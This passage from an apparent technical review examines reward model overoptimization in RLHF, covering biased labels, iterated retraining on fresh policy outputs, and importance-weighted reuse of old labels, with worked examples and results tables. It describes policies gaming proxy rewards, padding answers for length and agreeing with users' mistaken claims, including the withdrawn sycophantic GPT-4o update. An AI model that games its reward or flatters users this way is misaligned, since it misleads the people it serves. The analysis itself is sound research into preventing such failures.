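Rafailov and colleagues also looked at response length as a simple feature that policies might exploit. They measured how well it predicted DPO's implicit reward, which depends on how much training has raised a response's probability. Length predicted the reward best for the smallest policy and under the strictest KL limits. They suggest that a policy with little capacity or little room to change relies on simple features. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not stop the overoptimization, so length can't be the only feature involved.

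### When the labels reward the wrong thing

Biased labels can make gold reward fall without the rare responses, extreme errors or movement towards unseen text involved in the cases so far. Suppose that half of the starting policy's replies accept a user's mistaken claim and half correct it. The gold reward is 1 for a correction and 0 for acceptance, but labellers comparing the two prefer acceptance 60% of the time. With unlimited labels, the reward model scores acceptance higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

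This reward model is perfectly calibrated to its labels, and the initial policy gives each kind of reply half the time. Optimising against the reward model with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 multiplies the odds that the policy accepts the mistake by 58. This raises the acceptance rate from 50% to 98% and lowers the average gold reward from 0.50 to 0.02. The KL divergence from the initial policy is only 0.61 nats, and no reply has become more than twice as likely. Labelling the new policy's outputs would not help, because people would still prefer the accepting reply 60% of the time.

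Whether this counts as overoptimization depends on the gold standard. Measured by the labellers' own preferences, the policy has improved.

A well-known example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model praised and agreed with almost anything. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on RLHF summarises OpenAI's account of the mistake. Part of the training reward came from a reward model fitted to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people gave ChatGPT's replies, and this signal overpowered the main rewards. Offline tests looked good and users in trials preferred the new version, though some expert testers felt that something was off.

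The ratings were of ChatGPT's own outputs, so they were closer to the policy than most preference data. The update still went wrong, apparently because the ratings favoured agreement over accuracy. One incident with several reward signals can't show how much of the failure came from biased ratings, but it does show that feedback on a system's own outputs doesn't always prevent sycophancy.

Whether new labels can correct length bias depends on how the bias arose. If longer answers in the original data happened to be better, as in Gao and colleagues' illustration, people will mark down the padded answers that a later policy writes, and a retrained reward model can learn to distinguish length from quality. But if people choose longer answers because they look more thorough, the new labels will have the same bias. Lambert thinks average users often judge answers this way.

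### Distribution shift or the wrong metric?

Researchers disagree about which of these problems matters most. Ackermann and colleagues blame distribution shift combined with a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly, while Liu and colleagues blame distribution shift combined with scarce data.

Lambert emphasizes measurement instead, writing that overoptimization "isn't a generalization problem, but a measurement/metric problem." The remark contrasts overoptimization with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on held-out ones. An overoptimized policy does earn more proxy reward, even on held-out prompts, but that reward diverges from what users want.

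This contrast doesn't rule out distribution shift. A policy can earn a high proxy reward on new prompts precisely because the reward model generalises badly to the policy's new responses. The same lecture also lists sources of error such as a reward model's inability to fit preferences perfectly and its overfitting to its training set. Lambert's claim is most persuasive for cases like the biased labels above, where the reward model predicts its labels perfectly and still trains the policy toward the wrong behaviour.

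Rafailov and colleagues present two prevailing explanations for overoptimization. One is that the reward model gives high scores to poor responses outside its training distribution. The other, which they call reward mis-specification, is that the reward model has learned spurious correlations and so prefers unintended behaviour. Ackermann and colleagues use "misspecification" more narrowly, for a reward model that cannot represent the true reward. A reward model can learn spurious correlations without being misspecified in this narrower sense, and vice versa. For example, a large network may be able to represent human preferences but still learn a spurious preference for length from a limited data set.

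The explanations make different predictions about a reward model with unlimited labels:

| Source of the errors | Who emphasises it | Unlimited labels from the starting policy | Unlimited labels from the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few labels on some responses | Liu and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues | Errors disappear | Errors disappear |
| A reward model that cannot represent the true reward | Ackermann and colleagues | Errors on the current policy's outputs can stay large | The fit is the best that this reward model allows on those outputs |
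| Labels that reward the wrong thing | Lambert | Errors remain | Errors remain |

The two explanations that Rafailov and colleagues list don't match these rows one to one. Unlimited labels on the current policy's responses would remove errors that exist only because the policy's text is new to the reward model. They would also remove a spurious correlation that came from the old sample of responses, but not one that reflects the labellers' own preferences.

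Even where the table predicts that errors disappear, they disappear only on responses that the current policy writes, and further optimisation changes those responses. Ackermann and colleagues accept that correcting a reward model for the current policy doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that errors become hard to correct once a policy stops producing varied alternatives. In the example with the mistaken claim, half of the starting policy's pairs contain one reply of each kind, but only 3.4% of the optimised policy's pairs do. Even if the labellers overcame their bias, the reward model would learn far less from a fixed labelling budget about the choice between the two kinds of reply.

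An experiment that only adds labels from the current policy can't separate all these causes. If the errors shrink, the old data may have been too scarce, or the reward model may have been unable to fit old and new text at once. Adding the same number of labels from the starting policy instead would help distinguish these two explanations, but only if there are enough labels to cover the rare responses that the policy has made common.

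## Does retraining on freshly labelled policy outputs close the gap?

If a reward model fails because the policy has moved away from the reward model's training data, retraining it on labels for the policy's current outputs should fix it. Iterated RLHF collects such labels repeatedly, so it is the most direct test of the distribution-shift explanation. So far, fresh labels have helped more than the same number of labels on the starting policy's outputs, but they narrow the proxy–gold gap without closing it.

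One round of the loop has five steps:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each prompt in a set.
2. Annotators pick the better response in each pair.
3. The developer combines the new comparisons with all, some or none of the earlier ones.
4. The developer trains a new reward model on the combined data.
5. The developer optimises a policy against the new reward model, beginning from the starting policy or from a later one.

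The resulting policy writes the responses for the next round. Because step 5 changes the policy again, the labels are always one round behind.

### Early rounds with human labels

Retraining the reward model on newly labelled policy outputs is as old as RLHF for language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the researchers kept collecting labels as a summarisation policy improved. Labellers preferred this policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs. The two methods worked about equally well on tasks that involved continuing a text in a given style, perhaps because those tasks need few labels. Stiennon and colleagues later switched to large batches, retraining on all the labels collected so far.

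Bai and colleagues regularly collected new labels on their policies' outputs and retrained their preference models on them. They believed these models became unreliable at high scores because the data contained few responses that good, and that an optimised policy would supply more. RLHF makes a policy's outputs less varied, so they collected responses from several snapshots of their policies at once.

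They also compared policies trained with two different preference models, each of which had learned from about 44,000 comparisons. The first preference model's comparisons were mostly between responses from models that had not been through RLHF. The second drew a third of its comparisons from that source, a third from responses that a preference model had selected as the best of several, and a third from RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second. The number of labels can't explain this result, but the prompts also differed, because each run drew its training prompts from its own comparisons.

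After the retraining rounds, Bai and colleagues' final preference model still overestimated how strongly crowdworkers would prefer later snapshots of the policy. A significant part of this discrepancy arose because the policy wrote only the final reply in each training conversation, which other models had begun, whereas the competing policies wrote every reply in the crowdworker tests. When a policy writes every reply, a change in its responses also changes the prompts it later receives.

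That preference model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the original source, 70% on best-of-several responses and 67% on responses from RLHF policies. It was trained on all three kinds, so its accuracy was probably lower on the last two because good responses are harder to tell apart, as Bai and colleagues concluded.

Meta adopted the same practice for its chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes weekly batches of human comparisons, totalling more than 1.4 million. Before each new round of tuning, the developers collected labels on the latest models' outputs, reasoning that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new distribution of samples. They did not test what would have happened without the new labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the need for labels on the policy's own outputs is still "not well documented", and that as of 2026 no open model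 has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### How much should extra rounds help?

Gao and colleagues used their scaling law to predict the benefit. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold reward follows d · (α − β log d), where d is again √KL and α and β are fitted constants. Now split the same distance into k rounds of length d/k, with a fresh reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

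gold reward = d · (α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining over k rounds adds β · d · log k to the predicted gold reward. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the peak becomes k times as high and occurs at k times the distance d, so four rounds would quadruple the best achievable gold reward. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

The fresh labels leave α unchanged. In their account, α includes the loss from the winner's curse described earlier, which persists because a new reward model has new noise for the policy to exploit.

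### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the loop under controlled conditions. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons in place of human annotators. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every method, and tested the policies on 2,000 unseen prompts.

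They varied three choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Only the latest round's; all rounds' pooled; a sample from all rounds, keeping the total at 1,000 |
| Reward | The latest reward model; an ensemble of all rounds' models; one model with their averaged parameters |
| Where the policy begins | The starting policy; the previous round's final policy; an interpolation between that policy and the one it began from |

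In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence under every way of combining the data, provided policy training restarted from the initial policy. Pooling all the data gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

Combining reward models helped less than pooling the data. With 70-million-parameter models, neither ensembles nor averaging clearly beat the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, ensembles did much better and came close to matching pooled data.

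Under the best combination, which pooled the data and restarted the policy, the average proxy and gold rewards moved closer together each round. The improvement levelled off after three rounds, and every method still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. This plateau is far from the steady growth in Gao and colleagues' formula, but it doesn't directly refute the formula, because restarting the policy prevents the distances from accumulating across rounds.

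### Comparing the distributions of scores

Average rewards can agree even when the highest scores don't, and optimisation depends heavily on those scores. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They first rescaled each reward to have mean zero and variance one. They then measured the similarity of any two scores a and b with a function such as exp(−(a − b)²/2), which is 1 for equal scores and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared discrepancy is

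MMD² = average similarity of two proxy scores + average similarity of two gold scores − 2 × average similarity of a proxy score and a gold score.

MMD² is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose half of the gold scores are −1 and half are 1, while 80% of the proxy scores are −0.5 and 20% are 2. Both sets have mean zero and variance one. The average similarities are 0.69 within the proxy scores, 0.57 within the gold scores and 0.54 between them, so MMD² is about 0.17. It reflects the proxy's small group of very high scores, which the mean and variance do not show.

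In Wolf and colleagues' runs, the discrepancy first shrank as the policy's text became more like the reward model's training data. It then rose again at high KL divergence in every round, and rose fastest in the first. One would expect this if a reward model is most reliable near its training data and the policy eventually moves past it.

However, the MMD does not measure whether the two models give high scores to the same responses. If the gold scores are normally distributed and the proxy reflects each score about the mean, the two distributions are identical and the MMD is zero, even though the proxy ranks every pair of responses in the wrong order. A low MMD is therefore weaker evidence of a good reward model than high on-policy accuracy would be.

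### Fresh labels or more labels?

Pooling provides newer labels and also more of them. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had learned from 4,000 comparisons and the first-round model from only 1,000. Gao and colleagues' reward models hardly beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 pairs, so quantity alone could matter a great deal here. The methods that kept the total fixed help to separate the two effects:

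| Reward model's training data | Comparisons | Gold reward when the policy restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy's outputs (round 1) | 1,000 | Collapses beyond about 200 nats |
| Latest policy's outputs (round 4) | 1,000 | Stays positive |
| Sample from all four rounds | 1,000 | Stays positive, slightly better |
| All four rounds pooled | 4,000 | Highest |

The methods in the top two rows use the same number of labels and start the policy from the same place. They differ mainly in whose outputs were labelled, and this determined whether the gold reward collapsed. That is good evidence that distribution shift caused the collapse, although the second row is the only method with just four seeds. The methods in the last two rows use similar sources, so pooling does better than sampling mainly because it has more labels.

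Wolf and colleagues did not train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's outputs, so we can't tell how much of pooling's benefit a developer could get by labelling more of those outputs.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared an offline and a periodic training method, using a 9-billion-parameter policy and up to 200,000 labels. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the annotators. In the offline method, the starting policy wrote every labelled response. In the periodic method, the researchers updated the policy after every 25,600 labels, each time pooling all the data and restarting the reward model and the policy. For the same number of labels, the periodic method gave a much higher win rate over the starting policy. The researchers add that shorter periods help more but require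 more training runs.

They chose the final policy in both methods by its win rate on test prompts, which hides any decline after the peak. The result therefore shows that fresh labels produce a better policy, but not that they prevent overoptimization. Their best method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of offline training on 200,000, but this tenfold reduction can't all be due to freshness, because the method also selected the pairs on which an ensemble disagreed most for labelling.

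Asghari and colleagues also tested an online method that updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. These fresh labels alone did not prevent earlier versions of the method from deteriorating sharply after improving for a while. The training signal for each response was its predicted chance of beating another response, minus one half. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a small positive constant to this signal, which makes every sampled response slightly likelier than it would otherwise become. The fix left the reward model unchanged, so the deterioration depended partly on how the policy learned from the scores.

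### Why an overoptimised policy may not recover

A better reward model doesn't necessarily fix a policy that has already overoptimised. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's final policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When they sampled labels the same way but started each round from the initial policy, policies improved every round. Interpolated policies improved on average, but the most badly overoptimised seeds did not recover.

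Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses that the policy samples. In the padded-answer example, the starting policy writes a good answer 9.9% of the time, so a batch of 256 responses contains about 25 good answers. If overoptimization has reduced that share to one in 10,000, the chance that a batch contains even one is 2.5%. A perfect reward model would give a good answer a high score, but the policy would rarely produce one to score.

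The loss of variety also makes new labels less informative and slows training by lowering the reward variance. If the KL penalty now measures distance from the overoptimised policy, it discourages a return to the earlier behaviour.

Restarting avoids these problems but discards the useful part of earlier training. *Llama 2* reports a related loss. Up to the third version, the developers fine-tuned each policy only on the best samples from the preceding one, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this. The fix changed the policy's training text, not the preference labels, but it suggests that the newest outputs alone are too narrow.

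### Does the loop settle down?

Wolf and colleagues connect the retraining loop to performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they later face. A reward model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outputs of the policy optimised against it leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining is known to converge steadily to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model changes the policy's outputs only slightly. PPO generally does not meet this condition.

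The earlier reward model that can only award points for length shows what may happen instead. Suppose each round supplies unlimited labels, and the policy begins again from the starting policy with β = 0.5:

| Round | Latest labels only: points per 100 words | Gold reward | Pooled labels: points per 100 words | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.87 | 0.12 | +0.87 | 0.12 |
| 2 | −0.29 | 0.06 | −0.17 | 0.07 |
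| 3 | +0.96 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| 4 | −0.41 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.09 |

When the reward model is retrained on only the latest labels, it alternates between favouring and penalising length. It favours length at first, penalises it after training on many padded answers, and favours it again after training on almost none. Pooling labels across rounds makes these swings smaller, but the second, third and fourth policies still have a lower gold reward than the starting policy's 0.10. A reward model that could score each kind of answer separately would give a gold reward of 0.45.

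Wolf and colleagues' results look more like the flexible case. The gap narrowed over the rounds with all three ways of combining the data, and it narrowed fastest with pooling. The first reward model in their experiment therefore probably failed more because it lacked relevant labels than because it couldn't represent the gold reward, even though it had about a hundredth of the gold model's parameters.

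### Human labels on a deployed model

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a much larger system. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta developed 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that plays characters in its messaging apps. Annotators compared responses, and the researchers periodically retrained a reward model of the same size on all the data collected so far. The table shows the accuracy of four successive reward models on batches of human comparisons from late 2024, in which annotators judged the last reply in an existing conversation.

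| Newest labels in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model was much less accurate on later batches than on those in its training data. Assuming that the researchers held the test pairs out of training, harder pairs can't explain the drop, because the December model was as accurate on the December batch as on the September one. A general shortage of labels can't explain it either, because adding the October and November batches raised accuracy on December's pairs only from 57.5% to 61.9%, while adding December's own labels raised it to 74.2%. When annotators chatted with the model themselves, accuracy on new batches rose from 50–55% before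 retraining to 63–67% afterwards.

These figures show how quickly labels can go out of date, but not how much of the change came from the policy. Users' requests, the product's features and the annotators' questions changed over the same period. The responses also came from a pool of models and from special rewriting instructions, not just the latest policy.

The prompts also went out of date. Nie and colleagues trained the same model on users' conversations with either its latest version or earlier ones, then tested both resulting models on users. Training on the recent conversations increased depth of engagement, a measure of how much active users engaged, by 10.6% relative to training on the older ones. As in Bai and colleagues' tests, the prompts include the policy's own earlier replies, so old prompts preserve an old policy's style.

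Regular retraining did not prevent overoptimization for Nie and colleagues. Their reward model rated version 12 of the policy above the previous version on 70.7% of prompts from users, compared with 50–65% for most of the successful versions, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. Among real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that they had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They capped the predicted win rate at 65%, and engagement rose again in versions 13 to 15. They also changed the annotation guidelines and the data to curb version 12's heavy use of emojis, so the cap may explain only part of the recovery.

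## Can old labels be reweighted to suit the new policy?

New labels are expensive, and annotators can't provide them until the policy has already changed. Importance weighting is a cheaper alternative that reuses the old labelled pairs, but counts a pair more heavily if the current policy is more likely to write it than the starting policy was. With enough old labels, this should give the same reward model as labelling the current policy's outputs. In practice, the exact weights are unusable for responses of ordinary length, and the main experiment on language models used weights so close to equal that they probably explain little of the improvement it found.

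### How the weights work

Take a single prompt, and let ℓ(A, B) be the reward model's average loss on responses A and B, given the choices labellers would make between them. If the current policy π writes the two responses independently, the reward model's loss on its outputs is

loss under π = Σ π(A) · π(B) · ℓ(A, B),

where the sum runs over all pairs. Multiplying and dividing each term by the starting policy's probabilities gives

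loss under π = Σ π₀(A) · π₀(B) · [ π(A)/π₀(A) · π(B)/π₀(B) ] · ℓ(A, B).

The reweighted loss is an average over the starting policy's pairs, with each pair's loss multiplied by the importance weights of its two responses. Labellers' preferences need no correction, because they don't depend on which policy wrote the responses.

In the earlier example with plain, good and padded answers, the policy at β = 0.5 raises the share of good answers from 9.9% to 35.9%, which gives them a weight of 3.63. It raises the share of padded answers from 0.1% to 19.8%, which gives them a weight of 198. A pair with one of each gets a weight of 3.63 × 198, or about 720. The faulty reward model scores the padded answer two points higher, so if the labeller chose the good one, the loss is 2.13. After weighting, this pair adds about 1,530 to the total loss, while a good–plain pair that the reward model ranks correctly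 adds only 0.56.

| Pair | Weight | Expected number in 10,000 old pairs | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and plain | 1.78 | 1,782 | 3,180 |
| Padded and plain | 97 | 18 | 1,750 |
| Padded and good | 720 | 2 | 1,430 |

The last column matches what 10,000 fresh pairs from the current policy would contain. With unlimited old labels, weighting would move the word-counting reward model from +0.87 to −0.46 points per 100 words, the same value that unlimited new labels would give.

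But weighting adds no information. Two comparisons now count as 1,430, so one careless labeller could change the result. A common measure of the information in weighted data is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. By this measure, the 1,802 mixed pairs contain about as much information as 34 equally weighted ones.

The method has three main conditions. First, the starting policy must give a positive probability to everything the current policy can write, which holds formally for language models. Second, the developer must know how likely the starting policy was to write each labelled response. This is easy if one saved model wrote them all, but usually impossible if they came from several models or from a commercial system that doesn't provide its probabilities. Third, the usual guarantees hold only if the weights are bounded. If the prompts change too, each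 weight needs an extra factor for the prompt. In *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025) applied weighting to DPO for shifts between training and deployment, and report that it helped in several scenarios.

### Why long responses break the method

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the importance weight is a product of per-token probability ratios, and small changes in them compound. The table shows the weight of a pair if every token in both responses has become 10% more likely or 10% less likely.

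| Tokens per response | Every token 10% likelier | Every token 10% less likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 13,800 | 0.00003 |
| 100 | 190 million | 0.0000000007 |

Researchers face the same problem when they use these ratios to correct policy updates. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the weight's variance grows exponentially with response length. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states that weights can span several orders of magnitude when an agent's output is long.

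Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that an accurate estimate needs roughly exp(KL) samples, provided that the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average. Each labelled pair contains two independent responses, so its KL divergence is twice that of one response. With about 278,000 pairs, as in the experiments described below, exact weights would work up to about 6 nats per response. At 30 nats per response, they would need about 10²⁶ pairs.

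Developers therefore make the weights less extreme and accept some bias. Flattening raises each weight w to a power η between 0 and 1. A relative weight replaces w with w/(α + (1 − α)w), which can't exceed 1/(1 − α). A third option is to take the geometric mean of the token ratios, but *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this is no longer an unbiased correction. *ReSPO* (2026) explains that it also makes the strength of the correction depend on length.

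### Reweighting during a training run

Ackermann and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply such methods to reward model drift. They rely on the misspecification argument described earlier, that the best fit to the starting policy's pairs is generally not the best fit after the first policy update. Ordinary reward modelling then gives an inconsistent estimate, one that doesn't converge to the right value as the data grow. The policy gradient, the direction of each policy update, depends on the reward model, so it is generally inconsistent too. Weighting the old pairs makes the reward model's estimate consistent again.

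The paper also derives an upper limit on the extra loss from using the unweighted reward model, and this limit doesn't shrink to zero with unlimited data. The extra loss itself could still be zero, so the limit doesn't show that the harm is large.

Their error bound for the weighted reward model shows the cost of large weights. With N pairs, a maximum weight of W and a maximum loss of C per pair, the weighted fit's loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

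4W · R + W · C · √( 2 · log(2/δ) / N ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well reward models of this kind can fit random noise, and it shrinks as N grows. Take 278,000 pairs, a maximum loss of 3 and δ = 0.05. The second term is 0.015 if all weights are one. With a maximum weight of 720 it is 11, which is useless when random guessing has a loss of 0.69.

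In theory, one should reweight and retrain after every policy update. That would be far too slow, so they use a staged version, called off-policy corrected reward modelling:

1. Train a reward model on the old pairs with equal weights.
2. Optimise the policy against it with PPO for 100,000 sampled responses.
3. Compute weights for the old pairs under the current policy, and retrain the reward model with them.
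4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reset the optimiser and the value network (which predicts rewards during PPO), and continue training the policy against the new reward model.

Repeating steps 3 and 4 adds further stages. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

The first test of the idea was a toy task with one prompt, where a "response" is a point in a two-dimensional square. The true reward is a wavy function of the point's position, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units, too small to fit the whole surface. On-policy accuracy, which was tracked directly, started high but fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then declined. Retraining with exact weights after 200,000 samples made the reward model more accurate near the current policy. After three rounds,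 the policy was close to the best possible, while ordinary PPO had stalled.

This clearly shows that drift can make a reward model less accurate and that reweighting old labels can repair it. But the task suits the method unusually well, because the reward model is misspecified by design and, in two dimensions, the starting policy's samples can cover most of the square.

### Results on language models

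For the language model experiments, an 8-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward. It labelled 278,496 pairs from each starting policy, always choosing the response with the higher gold reward. The table shows how often it preferred the policy's response to a reference response from the data set.

| Task and policy | Starting policy | DPO | PPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
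| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the three-stage method. The other rows use one seed each, and the 6.9-billion-parameter runs use GRPO instead of PPO. On summaries, ordinary PPO and the three-stage method both trained on 300,000 samples, so longer training can't explain the improvement.

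The three-stage method beat ordinary PPO or GRPO in every comparison, but the gains varied widely. The largest gain, 28 points, came with the 2.8-billion-parameter policy, for which PPO did much worse than DPO. Ackermann and colleagues lacked the resources to tune the KL penalty for each model, so part of that gain may reflect a poorly configured baseline.

They repeated the summarisation experiment, using GPT-4.1 nano both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. PPO won 57.0% of comparisons with the reference summaries, two stages won 62.9% and three stages won 70.4%. So the result doesn't depend on one gold model, though this check can't detect errors in the judge that also affected its training labels.

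Going beyond three stages brought a smaller gain. In a single-seed run, the win rate rose from 71.7% after three stages to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five.

### How much did the weights contribute?

All of the main language model experiments used η = 0.001 and α = 0.9. A pair whose exact weight is w therefore got a weight of

( w / (0.9 + 0.1w) )^0.001.

This gives a weight of 1.0023 for the padded–good pair, whose exact weight is 720, and 1.0005 for the good–plain pair, whose exact weight is 1.78. The first pair should count about 400 times as much as the second, but it counts only 0.2% more. No pair can get a weight above 10^0.001, or 1.0023. Weights can fall further than they can rise, but even a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely keeps a weight of about 0.9.

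If we ignore the minor effect of α and assume the policy has reached the optimum for its KL penalty β, its exact weights are proportional to exp(r/β). Raising them to the power η gives exp(ηr/β), the weights for a policy trained with a penalty of β/η. With β = 0.5 and η = 0.001, the reward model is therefore fitted to the outputs of a policy trained at β = 500, which has barely moved. In the example, padded answers would make up 0.1006% of the weighted data, but they make up 19.8% of the current policy's answers.

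Ackermann and colleagues suggest that their setting roughly matches the geometric mean of the token ratios for 106-token chat responses. But a pair of responses has 212 tokens, and the geometric mean over all of them corresponds to an exponent of about 0.005, so their setting makes the weights closer to equal than the geometric mean would.

An ablation that removed parts of the method shows what else could have produced the improvement. The researchers ran it on the summarisation task with the 1-billion-parameter policy and one seed.

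| Training method | Win rate | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with optimiser and value network reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate by 7.9 points. The full method raised it by 9.0 points after two stages, which leaves 1.1 points, or about an eighth of the gain, for everything else. After three stages, the full method's gain was 12.1 points, which leaves 4.2 points, or about a third. The three-stage comparison may understate the effect of moving the reference, because the paper doesn't say how many times the ablation moved it.

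Even these remainders partly reflect retraining itself, which produces a new reward model with somewhat different random errors. Errors that the policy had learned to exploit in the first model may no longer raise its score. Measuring the effect of the weights would require retraining on the same pairs with equal weights, and the paper reports no such run. The standard deviation between seeds was two to three points in the main experiment, so a difference of 1.1 points in one seed is weak evidence of any effect.

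The results for other exponents lead to the same conclusion. With two stages and no relative weighting, the win rate was 74.3% at η = 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, so a thirtyfold change in the exponent had no consistent effect. At 0.03, the correction is no longer negligible, since the pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely would get a weight of 0.05, yet the policy did no better than at 0.001. All four settings beat PPO, which scored 64.4% in this set of runs.

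Retraining the reward model every 10,000 samples gave clearly worse results than retraining it every 100,000. If an outdated reward model were the main obstacle, more frequent retraining should have helped, so this result doesn't support that theory either. Ackermann and colleagues suggest instead that the value network is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples after each reset.

They report gold rewards and win rates for the language models, but not on-policy accuracy. Only the toy task, which used exact weights, directly shows that reweighting made the reward model more accurate.

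### Why moving the KL reference helps

If the policy reached its optimum in every stage, moving the reference without changing the reward model would simply weaken the penalty. The first stage gives a policy π₁ proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). Using π₁ as the reference, the second stage gives

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) = π₀ · exp(2r/β),

which is the optimum for a penalty of β/2. In the padded-answer example, two stages at β = 1 would produce the policy shown earlier for β = 0.5, and the average gold reward would fall from 0.19 to −0.04. Moving the reference is therefore no protection against overoptimization. It helps if the original penalty stopped the policy too early.

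That seems to have happened in the ablation. The policy improved by 7.9 points against the original reward model, whose scores therefore remained useful well after ordinary PPO had levelled off. A strong penalty probably caused much of what looked like damage from an outdated reward model.

A weaker penalty may not fully explain the method's advantage. Ackermann and colleagues also ran ordinary PPO with five penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.05. Some weaker penalties raised the gold reward, but none matched the full method, even at the same KL divergence. PPO only approximates the optimum, so several short moves may work better in practice than a single long one. The comparison leaves out the run that moved only the reference, so it doesn't show whether the remaining advantage came from the reward model or from the gradual moves.

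Nvidia researchers developed a similar technique for a different reason. Ackermann and colleagues describe the "reference resets" in Nvidia's ProRL method as identical to their moved-reference ablation. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) use such resets, and also reset the optimiser, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They found that the KL term could come to dominate training and shrink the policy's updates. When they extended their first run without a reset, its score on programming problems dropped sharply, but after a reset the validation scores kept improving. Their rewards came from programs that checked the answers, not from a learned reward model that could become outdated, so resets can evidently help for reasons unrelated to reward model accuracy.

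### Would stronger weights work?

Less flattened weights might have more effect, but that effect may not last in a large network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a deep network early in training, but that their effect fades over repeated passes through the data if the network can classify all its training examples correctly. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a theoretical account of this.

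The Bradley–Terry loss on a correctly ranked pair approaches zero as the difference between the two scores grows, even if the loss is multiplied by 720 or by 0.01. A network that can rank every training pair correctly can therefore bring the weighted and unweighted losses arbitrarily close to zero in the same way. Weights have a lasting effect only when the network has to fit some pairs less well to fit others better, as the word-counting model and the four-unit network must. Stopping training early preserves some of the effect, and Byrd and Lipton found that certain forms of regularisation, which discourage extreme parameter values, restore part of it.

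### Weighting by the policy's probability alone

A developer can't compute the ratio without knowing how likely the old responses were under the policy that wrote them. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by leaving out the denominator. Its method, weighted preference optimization, multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by π(A) · π(B), the current policy's probability of writing both responses.

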